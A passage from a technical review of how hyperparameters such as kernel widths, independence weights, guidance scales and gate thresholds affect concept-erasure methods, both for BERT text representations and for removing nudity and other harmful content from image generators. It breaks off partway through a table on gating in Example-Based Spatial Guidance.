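They swept the kernel width and two of the weights, τ₁ and τ₂, using BERT's representations of the biographies. Narrower kernels erased more aggressively, which they attribute to spurious dependencies, but the trade-off curves were similar across a broad range of widths. Very large values of τ₁ and τ₂ made the curve slightly worse, and erasure took more rounds to reach the same leakage. Because these sweeps compare whole curves, they understate how sensitive the method is at a fixed number of rounds, where large weights would leave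 more leakage. The sweep also kept τ₁ and τ₂ equal and left the weights in the second step unchanged, so it does not show what each weight does separately.

Training length within each round also matters. On the biographies, the encoder trains for 30 iterations in the first round and 25 in each later round. According to Akbari and colleagues, too little training can lose useful information. Training first without the erasure term can help, but too much of this initial training can produce vectors too complex for the smooth functions used in HSIC to constrain well.

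More training cannot replace the second step. When Akbari and colleagues trained only the encoder in one long run, gender and profession accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated while gender accuracy was still above chance. This happened with one hidden layer and with four.

The data also affect how much other information is lost at a given level of erasure. Akbari and colleagues erased race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets while trying to keep sentiment. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated. In the most skewed version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English.

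| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy with race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss in accuracy to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. The association between sentiment and race may itself explain most of the loss. Suppose a sentiment classifier is right with probability a, its mistakes don't depend on race, and the test data have the same 80% skew. A guess of race from its output is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. Keeping that probability at or below 55% limits sentiment accuracy to about 58%, close to the measured figure. Under these assumptions, no choice of kernel width or weights would avoid that loss.

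### The conditional autoencoder and its independence weight

Simai and colleagues come within about one point of chance on the biographies in a single training run. Their conditional autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each representation into a vector of 512 numbers, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the original from this vector and the gender label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can leave gender out without making reconstruction worse. The training loss is

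L = L_rec + λ L_ind

L_rec is the mean squared reconstruction error, L_ind is the HSIC between the compressed vectors and gender, and λ is the independence weight.

The method preserves information through reconstruction, whereas Obliviator maximises HSIC with the original vectors. Simai and colleagues argue that maximising HSIC in this way favours information that the chosen kernel emphasises. Reconstruction does not depend on the kernel, although the method's erasure term still does.

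The effect of λ depends on whether the penalty is squared. HSIC is the square of a measure of dependence, but Simai and colleagues describe their implementation as using the unsquared measure. Suppose allowing a small dependence h lowers the reconstruction error by ch. With a squared penalty, the loss is lowest at h = c/(2λ), so some dependence remains however large λ is. With an unsquared penalty, the best h is zero once λ exceeds c. This could help explain why raising λ beyond a certain point has little effect.

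In Simai and colleagues' sweep of λ on BERT's representations of the biographies, profession accuracy stayed at about 76–77% for values from 0.1 to 0.5. At λ = 5, profession accuracy was 72.29% and gender accuracy was 54.67%, which is the 500-epoch result in the earlier table. Larger values erased little more. They conclude that the method is "not highly sensitive to the exact choice" of λ and has a broad, stable operating range.

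The figures support part of this claim. Profession accuracy fell by only four or five points when λ rose at least tenfold, with no sudden collapse. But leakage kept falling as λ rose towards 5, so values between 0.1 and 5 are not interchangeable for anyone who needs gender accuracy close to chance. If there is a stable range for strict erasure, it starts near 5. Gender accuracy there is only a point above chance and can barely fall further, so a flat curve is weak evidence of stability.

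Training length had about as much effect as λ. In the same table, going from 200 to 500 epochs lowered gender accuracy by 5.7 points and profession accuracy by 4.0, about the same drop in profession accuracy as raising λ from 0.5 to 5. Gender accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points per 100 epochs, and 500 was the longest run tested, so training may not have converged. Because Simai and colleagues varied λ and the number of epochs separately, their results cannot show whether a smaller λ with longer training would have worked equally well, or whether a larger λ would have made 200 epochs enough.

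There is better evidence that the settings transfer between datasets. Simai and colleagues selected λ = 5 and 500 epochs for the biographies and for both datasets of tweets. It is less clear how well one value of λ transfers between language models, because the scale of the reconstruction error differs. In their steering experiments, this error was 0.0014 for DeepSeek and 0.0643 for LLaMA, so the same λ may strike a different balance in each model.

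The choice of HSIC estimator has a smaller effect. A similarity matrix for a batch of 16,384 examples has about 270 million entries, so the experiments use a random-feature approximation. Across matched settings, the exact and approximate versions differed by at most 1.9 points in task accuracy minus leakage. An exact estimate on batches of 8,192 differed from the approximate one on batches of 16,384 by 3.2 points on the biographies.

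### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger return to deleting directions, but choose them with a nonlinear measure. Their method, LEOPARD, trains a projection to make the class distributions match, and measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Squared MMD is the average similarity within one class plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. For two equally common classes, it is eight times the HSIC defined above, so the kernel width has the same role.

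LEOPARD's main constant is the rank, which here means the number of dimensions kept. LEOPARD works much better if LEACE first makes the class means equal, which MMD matching doesn't explicitly enforce. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions kept, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy without LEACE and 55.9% with it, compared with 53.5% for chance. The table shows results with LEACE applied first.

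| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Reducing the rank from 500 dimensions to 250 lowered gender accuracy by 20 points and profession accuracy by 5.4, while reducing it from 150 to 50 lowered gender accuracy by only 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best, and suggest setting a limit on leakage and choosing the largest rank that meets it. The range of acceptable ranks can be narrow. If gender accuracy must be within three points of chance and profession accuracy at least 65%, only rank 150 passes out of the 15 they tested. Allowing gender accuracy to be four points above chance adds rank 200.

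Another weight keeps the trained matrix close to an orthogonal projection. After training, LEOPARD replaces the matrix with the nearest exact projection, which could undo some of the erasure if the matrix has drifted too far. Saillenfest and Lemberger set this weight to 100/r² for the biographies, where r is the rank, and train for 100 epochs.

They add up five kernels, with widths from an eighth of the average distance between vectors to twice that distance, to avoid relying on a single width. They report that a single kernel gives results "of comparable magnitude" and that using more than two helps only marginally. But the difference is substantial near chance. With 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 61.8% with one kernel, 57.2% with two and 55.9% with five. With one kernel and only 50 dimensions, gender accuracy was still 58.1%, higher than with five kernels and 150 dimensions, and profession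 accuracy had fallen to 57.8%.

Batch size matters in a similar way, because small batches give noisier estimates of MMD. At 150 dimensions, cutting the batch size from 8,192 to 512 raised gender accuracy from 55.9% to 63.8%. Profession accuracy also rose, from 65.5% to 69.1%, so part of the change was weaker erasure. But batches of 512 with 50 dimensions gave 58.2% for gender and 62.2% for profession, which is worse on both than batches of 8,192 with 200 dimensions (57.3% and 68.1%). Batch size made much less difference on the tweets. Someone who sweeps only the rank could blame the method for a limit that comes from the batch size or the kernels.

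### What the theorems guarantee

Simai and colleagues prove that their autoencoder erases a concept perfectly if it meets two conditions. The decoder must reconstruct every representation X exactly, and the compressed vector Z must be independent of the concept C across the whole population, not just in a sample. No classifier can then predict C from Z better than a constant guess, and no other vector that is computed from X and independent of C keeps more information about X than Z does.

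The second part holds because, when Z is independent of C, the information Z contains about X equals H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term does not depend on the encoder. The second term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z and C are known, and exact reconstruction makes it zero.

The proof assumes that each representation combines the concept with other content that is independent of it. The biographies don't meet this assumption, because profession is correlated with gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the conditions data must meet for perfect erasure and limits on how much information can remain afterward. Perfect erasure is easy if nothing else has to be preserved, since a function that outputs random vectors achieves it.

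Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the independence assumption is violated, using artificial data and varying how strongly the concept depended on one of three other variables. A nonlinear probe for the concept stayed near chance at every level of dependence. The two unrelated variables remained almost intact, while the related one became harder to recover as the dependence grew. This suggests the method degrades gradually, although the experiment used λ = 50, ten times the value chosen for the biographies.

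The theorem does not include λ, the kernel width or the number of epochs. Simai and colleagues note that it describes representations that meet the two conditions and does not show that training will find them. Training minimises an estimate of HSIC on batches, balances it against reconstruction error and stops after a chosen number of epochs. A low HSIC in training therefore doesn't establish independence in the population.

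They checked for remaining dependence with a permutation test, which compares HSIC on held-out data with its values after shuffling the labels. At their 5% significance level, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance. On one of the tweet datasets, the test rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 erased vectors, four of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. HSIC was at least 84 times lower than before erasure, so the remaining dependence was weak, but an attacker with thousands of labelled examples might still be able to use it.

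## Guidance coefficients in image generators

The methods described so far change each representation once. A diffusion model generates an image in many steps, often 50, and makes a new prediction at each one. Many erasure methods shift these predictions away from the concept, and the guidance coefficient sets the size of the shift.

### Noise prediction and classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise mixed into its training pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. Models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, the latent z, and also receive a text prompt c. Below, ε(z, c) is the noise the model predicts with the prompt, and ε(z) is the noise it predicts without one.

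Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make both predictions by randomly leaving out the label that describes the picture. During generation, their method combines the two:

ε̂ = ε(z) + ω(ε(z, c) − ε(z))

The difference in brackets is the prompt's direction, and ω is the guidance scale. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the model ignores the prompt at ω = 0, and when ω is above 1 it also moves away from the unprompted prediction. The experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 below use ω = 7.5. High values make pictures less varied, even without erasure. In an example by Ho and Salimans with three classes of points, stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and crowded it into a smaller area.

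### Too small and too large a push

To push a picture away from a concept, one can subtract the concept's direction, d = ε(z, concept) − ε(z), multiplied by a guidance coefficient k, from the model's prediction. Suppose a prediction consists of two numbers, one for nudity and one for the rest of the scene, and a picture looks natural only if both stay between −3 and 3. A user's prompt gives (2, 3), and the nudity direction is (2, 0.5) because it overlaps slightly with the scene.

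| k | Prediction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | nudity unchanged |
| 0.5 | (1, 2.75) | half the nudity remains |
| 1 | (0, 2.5) | nudity gone, scene slightly weaker |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | scene weaker, picture still natural |
| 3 | (−4, 1.5) | picture no longer natural |
| 10 | (−18, −2) | far outside the natural range, scene reversed |

If the first number must be at most 0.2, the operating range is 0.9 to 2.5. Doubling the direction's length, to (4, 1), halves both limits, to 0.45 and 1.25. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the direction it multiplies, which can differ between concepts, models and steps.

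No simple box separates natural pictures from others in a real model, but *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem. Early steps bring the latent into the region of natural images and settle the layout, while later steps fill in details. Pushing the latent away from a concept does not specify where it should go instead, so a push in the early steps can keep it from ever reaching the region of natural images.

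The same guidance coefficient can be harmless or destructive depending on when it acts. In one test of a 50-step generation, reversing the prompt's direction after about 5 steps destroyed the picture's structure. Reversing it after about 15 steps changed details such as a person's occupation or age but kept the picture natural, and reversing it after about 25 steps affected only fine details.

### Training the push into the weights

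Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the push into the model's weights. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target, and the edited model learns to match it when the prompt names the concept. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the training loss is the squared difference between the edited model's prediction and

ε(z) − η(ε(z, c) − ε(z))

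where both predictions come from the frozen copy. At η = 0, the edited model would treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. With a positive η, the name pushes the picture away from the concept. A variant called ESD-x changes only the layers that connect the picture to the prompt, which suits concepts that users request by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits concepts such as nudity that can appear without a request.

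The guidance scale ω used at generation multiplies η, so changing it after erasure also changes the erasure strength. If training reaches its target exactly and leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, the concept's direction in the edited model is −ηd, and classifier-free guidance scales it to −ωηd. At ω = 7.5, this is −7.5d for η = 1 and −22.5d for η = 3.

Real training is less exact because, as Li and colleagues point out, the prompted and unprompted predictions share weights, so changing one also changes the other. When they erased "cat" with ESD, prompts for cats often produced pictures with artifacts. They also tried applying the ESD loss only to the later steps, but this still disturbed the early ones, probably because all steps share weights. Their method adds loss terms to keep the early predictions and the unprompted predictions from changing.

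The value of η varies among papers that use ESD as a baseline. To remove nudity, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) used 3 for ESD-x and both 1 and 3 for ESD-u. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used 1 for ESD-x. Results for "ESD" in two papers can therefore come from training targets that differ threefold in strength. The 2024 paper also suggests that negative guidance is a poor training target in itself, in which case tuning η would have limited benefit.

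### Safe Latent Diffusion and its cap

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and applies the push during generation. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a term to classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε(z) + ω[ε(z, p) − ε(z) − μ ⊙ (ε(z, S) − ε(z))]

Here p is the user's prompt, S is a text that lists unwanted content, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry has its own coefficient:

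μ = min(1, s·|ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)|)

The safety scale s is the constant that users set. SLD applies this formula only to entries where ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) is below a threshold, and sets μ to zero elsewhere. The original paper prints "max" in the formula, although its text describes a cap. The code uses "min", and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives that version.

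Because of the cap, raising s affects only entries whose coefficient is still below 1. The table shows μ for three entries that pass the threshold.

| Safety scale s | Difference of 0.0005 | Difference of 0.005 | Difference of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Schramowski and colleagues recommend values of s from 100 to 3,000 and write that large ones have "no adverse effect" such as image artifacts. The cap makes this plausible, since raising s above 3,000 can only affect entries with differences below about 0.0003. A sweep over s would therefore barely change the erasure strength, but would make SLD look insensitive to it.

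The total push can exceed the cap because the guidance scale multiplies μ. At ω = 7.5, an entry with μ = 1 moves by 7.5 times the concept direction. SLD also adds a momentum term, which is a fraction of a running average of earlier pushes. If the direction stays constant and the fraction is 0.5, the push gradually doubles to 15 times the concept direction.

SLD has four presets, from Weak to Max, which differ in the safety scale, the threshold, the momentum and the number of initial steps without a push. Kil and colleagues tested them on I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They counted a picture as a success if a vision-language model found no full violation and the picture still showed relevant subject matter (for nudity, a person). The table gives their results for 60 self-harm prompts with the cap in place.

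| Setting | Success | Full violation | Irrelevant picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 43.3% | 55.0% | 1.7% |
| SLD-Weak | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| SLD-Medium | 45.0% | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| SLD-Strong | 36.7% | 5.0% | 58.3% |
| SLD-Max | 5.0% | 8.3% | 86.7% |

Even with the cap, SLD-Max did far worse than no erasure, because most of its pictures no longer showed anything relevant. But success rose from 25.2% with Weak to 67.5% with Max on 151 nudity prompts from P4DN, a benchmark of prompts that attackers optimised to get around safeguards. The pictures for ordinary prompts also drifted further from those of the original model. Their FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, rose from 11.09 to 18.46. The best preset therefore depends on the concept, and a stronger one can also affect unrelated prompts.

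### The sweep without the cap

Kil and colleagues removed the cap to see how SLD responds when the scale can change the push freely. They compared it with their own method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), which pushes towards a safe alternative as well as away from the unwanted content:

ε̂ = ε̂(prompt) + s·M ⊙ (d(safe) − d(harmful))

M is a mask with higher values where the picture seems to contain the unwanted content. For a naked body, the safe alternative might be a clothed one. EBSG uses several such pairs of unwanted and safe content for each concept, and starts guiding the image only after a gate detects the concept.

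They tested scales of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 60 I2P prompts for sexual content and 50 generation steps.

| Method | Best success rate | Scale at the best rate | Success at 500 | Irrelevant at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBSG | at least 96.7% | 10 to 100 | 73.3% | at most 25% |
| SLD-Weak, no cap | 87% | 100 | 67% | 33% |
| SLD-Medium, no cap | 88% | 100 | 53% | 47% |
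| SLD-Strong, no cap | 83% | 50 to 100 | 43% | 57% |
| SLD-Max, no cap | 80% | 50 | 15% | 85% |

EBSG kept its success rate at or above 96.7% over a tenfold range of scales, while each SLD preset did best at only one or two of the tested scales. At a scale of 500, success and irrelevance add up to 100% for every SLD preset, so none of the pictures was a full violation. A detector that checked only for nudity could have rated this setting perfect, although SLD-Max made 51 of the 60 pictures irrelevant.

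Kil and colleagues call the experiment a stress test of modified baselines, not a test of standard SLD. It covers one concept, and they deliberately removed the cap. They also caution that the same scale does not produce an equally large push in different methods. A value of 500 is 25 times the scale they chose for EBSG on this concept. The mask weakens the push in regions where it detects little unwanted content, but the sweep does not show that the mask is the reason EBSG stays stable.

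Removing the cap may have hurt SLD. SLD-Max succeeded on 86.7% of the same prompts with the cap and on 80% at its best scale without it. That gap is only four pictures, and SLD-Max's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.0 to 4.8 points across three repeated runs on other nudity prompts. The differences between the presets' best rates are similarly small and could also be due to chance, but the collapse at 500 is much too large to be explained that way.

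EBSG's wide range was also measured on the concept it handles best. In the main experiments, it succeeded on 98.3% of prompts for sexual content but only 46.7% of those for illegal activity. The success rate can stay near 100% even when the pictures change moderately, especially since it also counts partial violations as successes. The sweep did not measure unrelated prompts, so the range from 10 to 100 applies to success on nudity prompts and may not hold for retention in general.

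### How the best scale moves between concepts and models

Kil and colleagues used small sets of held-out prompts to choose a separate EBSG scale for each concept and model.

| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Violence | 22.5 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Self-harm | 7.5 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Shocking content | 27.5 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Illegal activity | 25 | 1.5 | 17 |
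| Harassment | 30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Hate | 27.5 | 1.0 | 28 |

The chosen scale varies fourfold between concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1, it ranges from 0.75 to 3 when the results include a second set of prompts that describe harmful scenes through metaphors. The ratio between the two models' scales ranges from 10 to 28, so no single factor converts one model's scales into the other's. Self-harm has the lowest scale on both models, but harassment has the highest on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a middling one on FLUX.1.

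One possible reason for the low values on FLUX.1 is that it takes the guidance scale as an input, which could make the concept directions in its predictions longer. FLUX.1 also predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise. This difference alone does not explain the low values, because Stable Diffusion 3 also predicts a velocity and its scales run from 15 to 25.

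The scale probably needs less precise tuning than the table suggests. Kil and colleagues also chose the gate and mask thresholds for each concept, so a higher scale may partly make up for a stricter threshold. A single shared setting for all seven concepts still worked, though less well. In the sweep on sexual content, results differed little between scales of 10 and 100. That range contains all but one of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 values and none of the FLUX.1 values, so someone who moved a scale of 20 from one model to the other would be far outside the tested settings.

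The number of generation steps also matters, because the push is applied repeatedly. EBSG's average success rate over the seven concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 73.6% with the 50 steps used in the main experiments to 60.2% with 10 steps and 52.4% with 5. Kil and colleagues kept each concept's scale the same as they reduced the steps, so a larger scale might have recovered some of the loss.

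### Autoregressive image models

Some image generators build a picture from a sequence of visual tokens, small units that they choose one at a time, much as a language model chooses words. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, adapt ESD to these models. (Obliviate is unrelated to Obliviator, the method for text representations.) The frozen model gives every possible token a score, once with the concept as its prompt and once without a prompt. The training target is

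score without prompt − η(score with concept − score without prompt)

When the model turns these scores into probabilities, each token's target probability is proportional to q(q/r)^η, where q is its probability without a prompt and r is its probability when the prompt is the concept. Suppose only three tokens are possible: an ordinary one (q = 0.79, r = 0.399), one that shows the concept (q = 0.20, r = 0.60) and an odd one that would spoil the picture (q = 0.01, r = 0.001).

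| η | Ordinary token | Concept token | Odd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5% | 24% |
| 3 | 38% | 0.05% | 62% |

An η of 1 removes most of the concept. By an η of 3, the odd token has become the most likely choice, although its probability in the original model is very low with or without the concept. This happens because the concept lowers that probability even further, and η multiplies the difference. It is the autoregressive equivalent of leaving the region of natural images.

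The coefficient also amplifies any difference between the two predictions that is unrelated to the concept. If the predictions are computed from different partial pictures, much of the gap between their scores comes from the difference between the pictures. In Shakibania and colleagues' tests, training on targets built from such predictions damaged the model before erasing the concept. Obliviate avoids this by computing both predictions from the same partial picture.

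The experiments erased nudity from three models at different values of η. The detection rates below are averages over four sets of prompts. FID measures the quality of images generated from ordinary prompts, and lower is better.

| Model | η | Nudity detected | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | no erasure | 43.9% | 14.24 |
| | 1 | 4.7% | 14.72 |
| | 2 | 3.7% | 15.41 |
| | 3 | 3.7% | 16.09 |
| | 4 | 4.4% | 16.48 |
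| Emu3-Gen | no erasure | 39.9% | 12.14 |
| | 1 | 4.8% | 15.33 |
| | 1.25 | 6.3% | 17.24 |
| | 1.5 | 3.9% | 20.63 |
| | 2 | 2.3% | 25.62 |
| Janus-Pro | no erasure | 37.7% | 12.39 |
| | 1 | 10.8% | 12.56 |
| | 8 | 6.6% | 13.78 |
| | 10 | 6.3% | 12.31 |
| | 12 | 6.7% | 13.08 |

The useful range of the guidance coefficient η differs by model. On Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 halved the detection rate but raised FID by about 10 points. On Liquid, quadrupling η raised FID by less than 2 points and had little effect on detection. On Janus-Pro, values up to 12 were usable, and an η of 1 left noticeably more nudity than the higher values.

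Shakibania and colleagues chose an η of 2 for Liquid, 1 for Emu3-Gen and 10 for Janus-Pro, and concluded that precise tuning is not critical. Their results support this for Liquid, and for Janus-Pro between 8 and 12, but not for Emu3-Gen. The tenfold spread in chosen values also means that a new model needs its own sweep. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise from training, such as an η of 1.25 doing worse than 1 on every set of prompts and on FID for Emu3-Gen.

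The prompt that defines the concept to erase can matter more than η. For nudity on Emu3-Gen, the detection rate after erasure was 27.8% with a simple prompt and 4.8% with a more comprehensive one. Detail had the opposite effect for the Coca-Cola logo. A detector found the brand in 4.1% of Emu3-Gen's pictures when the prompt was "Coca-Cola logo", but in 91.2% when it was a detailed description of white handwritten script on a red background. A sweep over η with a poorly chosen prompt could therefore make the method look ineffective.

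### Why OrthoEraser needs a factor of 3

*OrthoEraser*, whose best scaling factor was 3, edits a representation h inside the generator. It breaks h down into many separate features and adds up those for harmful content to get a direction d. To protect benign features that overlap with the harmful ones, it removes the part of d that lies along them. It then subtracts the remainder, d*, multiplied by the scaling factor λ:

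h′ = h − λd*

Geometry may explain why the best value is so far above 1. Because d* is only part of d, subtracting it once does not cancel the whole harmful contribution. Measured along d, that contribution is |d|² and the edit removes λ|d*|², so they cancel when λ = |d|²/|d*|². If d* keeps a third of d's squared length, the right value is 3. Two thirds of the harmful contribution remains at λ = 1 and one third at λ = 2, while λ = 4 overshoots by a third. Protecting more benign features would shorten d* further and require a larger λ.

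In this derivation the harmful content declines steadily, whereas *OrthoEraser* describes a threshold at λ = 3. Both can be true if harmful content is recognisable only above a certain level, since a small change in λ could then move many pictures across that level at once. The paper illustrates the sweep with sample pictures instead of detection rates, so it is hard to judge how sharp the change is or how many pictures still show harmful content at λ = 2.

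## Thresholds that decide when erasure is applied

A method that pushes every input away from a concept also changes harmless inputs. Many methods therefore use a gate, which applies the intervention only when the concept's score exceeds a threshold.

A gate can miss the concept, which leaves the input unedited and adds to leakage, or it can trigger on a harmless input, which causes a needless edit and lowers retention. Raising the threshold causes more misses and fewer needless edits.

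Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless inputs and around 4 for inputs with the concept.

| Gate threshold | Concepts missed | Harmless inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

If both error rates must be at most 5%, the threshold can be anywhere from 1.64 to 2.36. If inputs with the concept had an average score of 6 instead of 4, the range would extend to 4.36. If their average were 3, no threshold would keep both error rates within the limit. The exact threshold therefore matters less when the score separates inputs with the concept from those without it more clearly.

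The share of edits that are needless also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 1 in 100 prompts asks for it and both error rates are 5%. Out of 10,000 prompts, the method correctly edits 95 and needlessly edits 495, so about five in six edits are needless. Tests that use only harmful prompts cannot measure these needless edits.

### Gates on the prompt

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, check the prompt before an image generator starts work. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, first turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of vectors that guides every later step. To find a direction for the concept, the method subtracts the embedding of an empty prompt from the embedding of the concept's name. It then computes α, the cosine of the angle between the user's prompt embedding and this direction. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, converts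 α into a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/γ))

The weight is 0.5 when α equals the threshold β. Smaller values of the constant γ make the weight rise more sharply around β. If the weight is at least τ, the activation threshold, the method multiplies the concept direction by the weight and subtracts the result from the prompt embedding. Otherwise, the embedding stays the same.

Xiong and colleagues used a γ of 0.02 and a τ of 0.5 for every task. They set β to −0.06 for explicit content, −0.12 for objects and about −0.3 for artistic styles and celebrities. The β values are probably negative because prompt embeddings are similar to the empty prompt's embedding, which the concept direction subtracts.

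Small changes in β can have large effects. The table shows what happens to a borderline prompt with an α of −0.06.

| β | (α − β)/γ | Weight | Share of the direction subtracted (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 88% |
| −0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −0.02 | −2 | 0.12 | none |

Lowering β by 0.04 nearly doubles the edit, and raising it by 0.04 cancels the edit. This shift is twice γ, although it is small on a scale from −1 to 1.

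For the same reason, a threshold set for one kind of concept may be useless for another. For example, a prompt with an α of −0.3 is borderline for an artistic style, but with the β for explicit content, its weight would be about 0.000006 and the method would leave the style in place.

To check that a suitable β exists, Xiong and colleagues generated three groups of 100 prompts for each of four test concepts, including "chair" and "Van Gogh". One group named the concept, one used synonyms, and one replaced the concept with something unrelated, such as a lamp instead of a chair. The cosines for the unrelated prompts overlapped little or not at all with those for the other two groups, so a threshold could be set between them. This is good evidence that a suitable β exists for prompts built from templates. Real prompts can be less direct, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous ones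 may receive a partial edit that affects related content.

They also varied γ from 0.02 to 1 while erasing ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and found little effect. The weight is 0.5 at α = β whatever the steepness, so if τ was 0.5 in these runs, the gate opened at the same cosine every time. But at γ = 1, the weight would be only slightly above 0.5 for every prompt that passed the gate. The small effect of γ would then mean that subtracting about half of the concept direction worked almost as well as subtracting nearly all of it.

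The sweep over τ used the same ten objects, with γ at 0.02 and β at its default of about −0.12. Leakage is how often a detector still found the erased object, and retention is how often it found the other nine when the prompt asked for them. The second column is calculated from the formula.

| τ | Gate opens at α of | Leakage, simple prompts | Leakage, reworded prompts | Retention | Combined score |
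|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.18 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 84.90% | 92.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% | 92.18 |
| 0.95 | −0.06 | 4.5% | 24.2% | 88.40% | 85.77 |

Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.05 nearly halved leakage on reworded prompts but reduced retention by about 2.5 points. These changes cancelled out in the combined score, the harmonic mean of retention and the two rates of successful erasure. Xiong and colleagues describe performance as highly stable across this range, which is true of the combined score but not of leakage or retention separately. The unedited model's retention was 87.33%, so the gate did no measurable harm to other objects at a τ of 0.5 but did some at 0.05.

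Raising τ did more damage than lowering it, probably because raising it affects prompts with larger weights. Lowering τ to 0.05 adds prompts with weights between 0.05 and 0.5, which receive at most half of the full edit. Raising it to 0.95 excludes prompts with weights between 0.5 and 0.95, which would otherwise have received at least half of the full edit.

The strict setting hurt results most on reworded prompts. "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" implies an airplane without using the word, so its score is probably closer to the threshold. Testing only simple prompts such as "A photo of" an airplane would have suggested that τ hardly matters.

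Xiong and colleagues report that β works best for these objects between about −0.12 and −0.06. Given the result at 0.95, values near −0.06 are probably riskier for reworded prompts than this range suggests, unless the sweep over β used a lower τ. If τ is 0.5, a β of −0.06 opens the gate at almost the same cosine as the strictest row of the table and gives every prompt a lower weight, so one would expect at least as much leakage.

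A gate on the prompt also can't respond to a concept that the model adds by itself, such as trees beside a road. For objects and explicit content, Xiong and colleagues therefore run a detector on the finished picture. If it finds the concept, they generate the picture again with a stronger edit. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, this reduced nudity detections from 47 to 1. However, they used NudeNet both to trigger the second attempt and to produce the final count, so the result may overstate the improvement.

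For objects, Xiong and colleagues measured the outcome with a different detector from the one in the gate. Leakage on reworded prompts fell from 6.4% to 2.0%, while retention fell from 87.38% to 85.56%. They attribute the drop in retention mainly to false alarms. The gate's detector sometimes mistook a truck for an automobile, so the method edited pictures that should have shown trucks.

### Gates during image generation

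Kil and colleagues check for the concept at every generation step instead of only once. Their method, EBSG, compares two directions in the model's noise predictions:

score = cos(ε(z, prompt) − ε(z), ε(z, concept) − ε(z))

The score is high when the user's prompt moves the picture in the same direction as the unwanted concept would. Once the score exceeds the threshold, guidance begins and stays on for all remaining steps.

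Once the gate opens, it stays open, so a single high score is enough to affect the rest of the generation. If a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold at each of 50 steps, the gate would open in 39% of generations. Scores at neighbouring steps are likely to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but each additional step still adds some risk of opening the gate by mistake.

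On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kil and colleagues used cosine thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.6, which correspond to angles of 60 and about 53 degrees. For the gate, they described the concept with broad terms such as "nudity" and "naked body". They used narrower descriptions to decide which parts of the picture to change and how.

They also tested EBSG without the gate, so guidance ran from the first step. The table gives success rates on 60 harmful prompts per concept. As in their other experiments, a picture with no relevant subject matter counts as a failure.

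| Concept | With gate | Without gate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0 |
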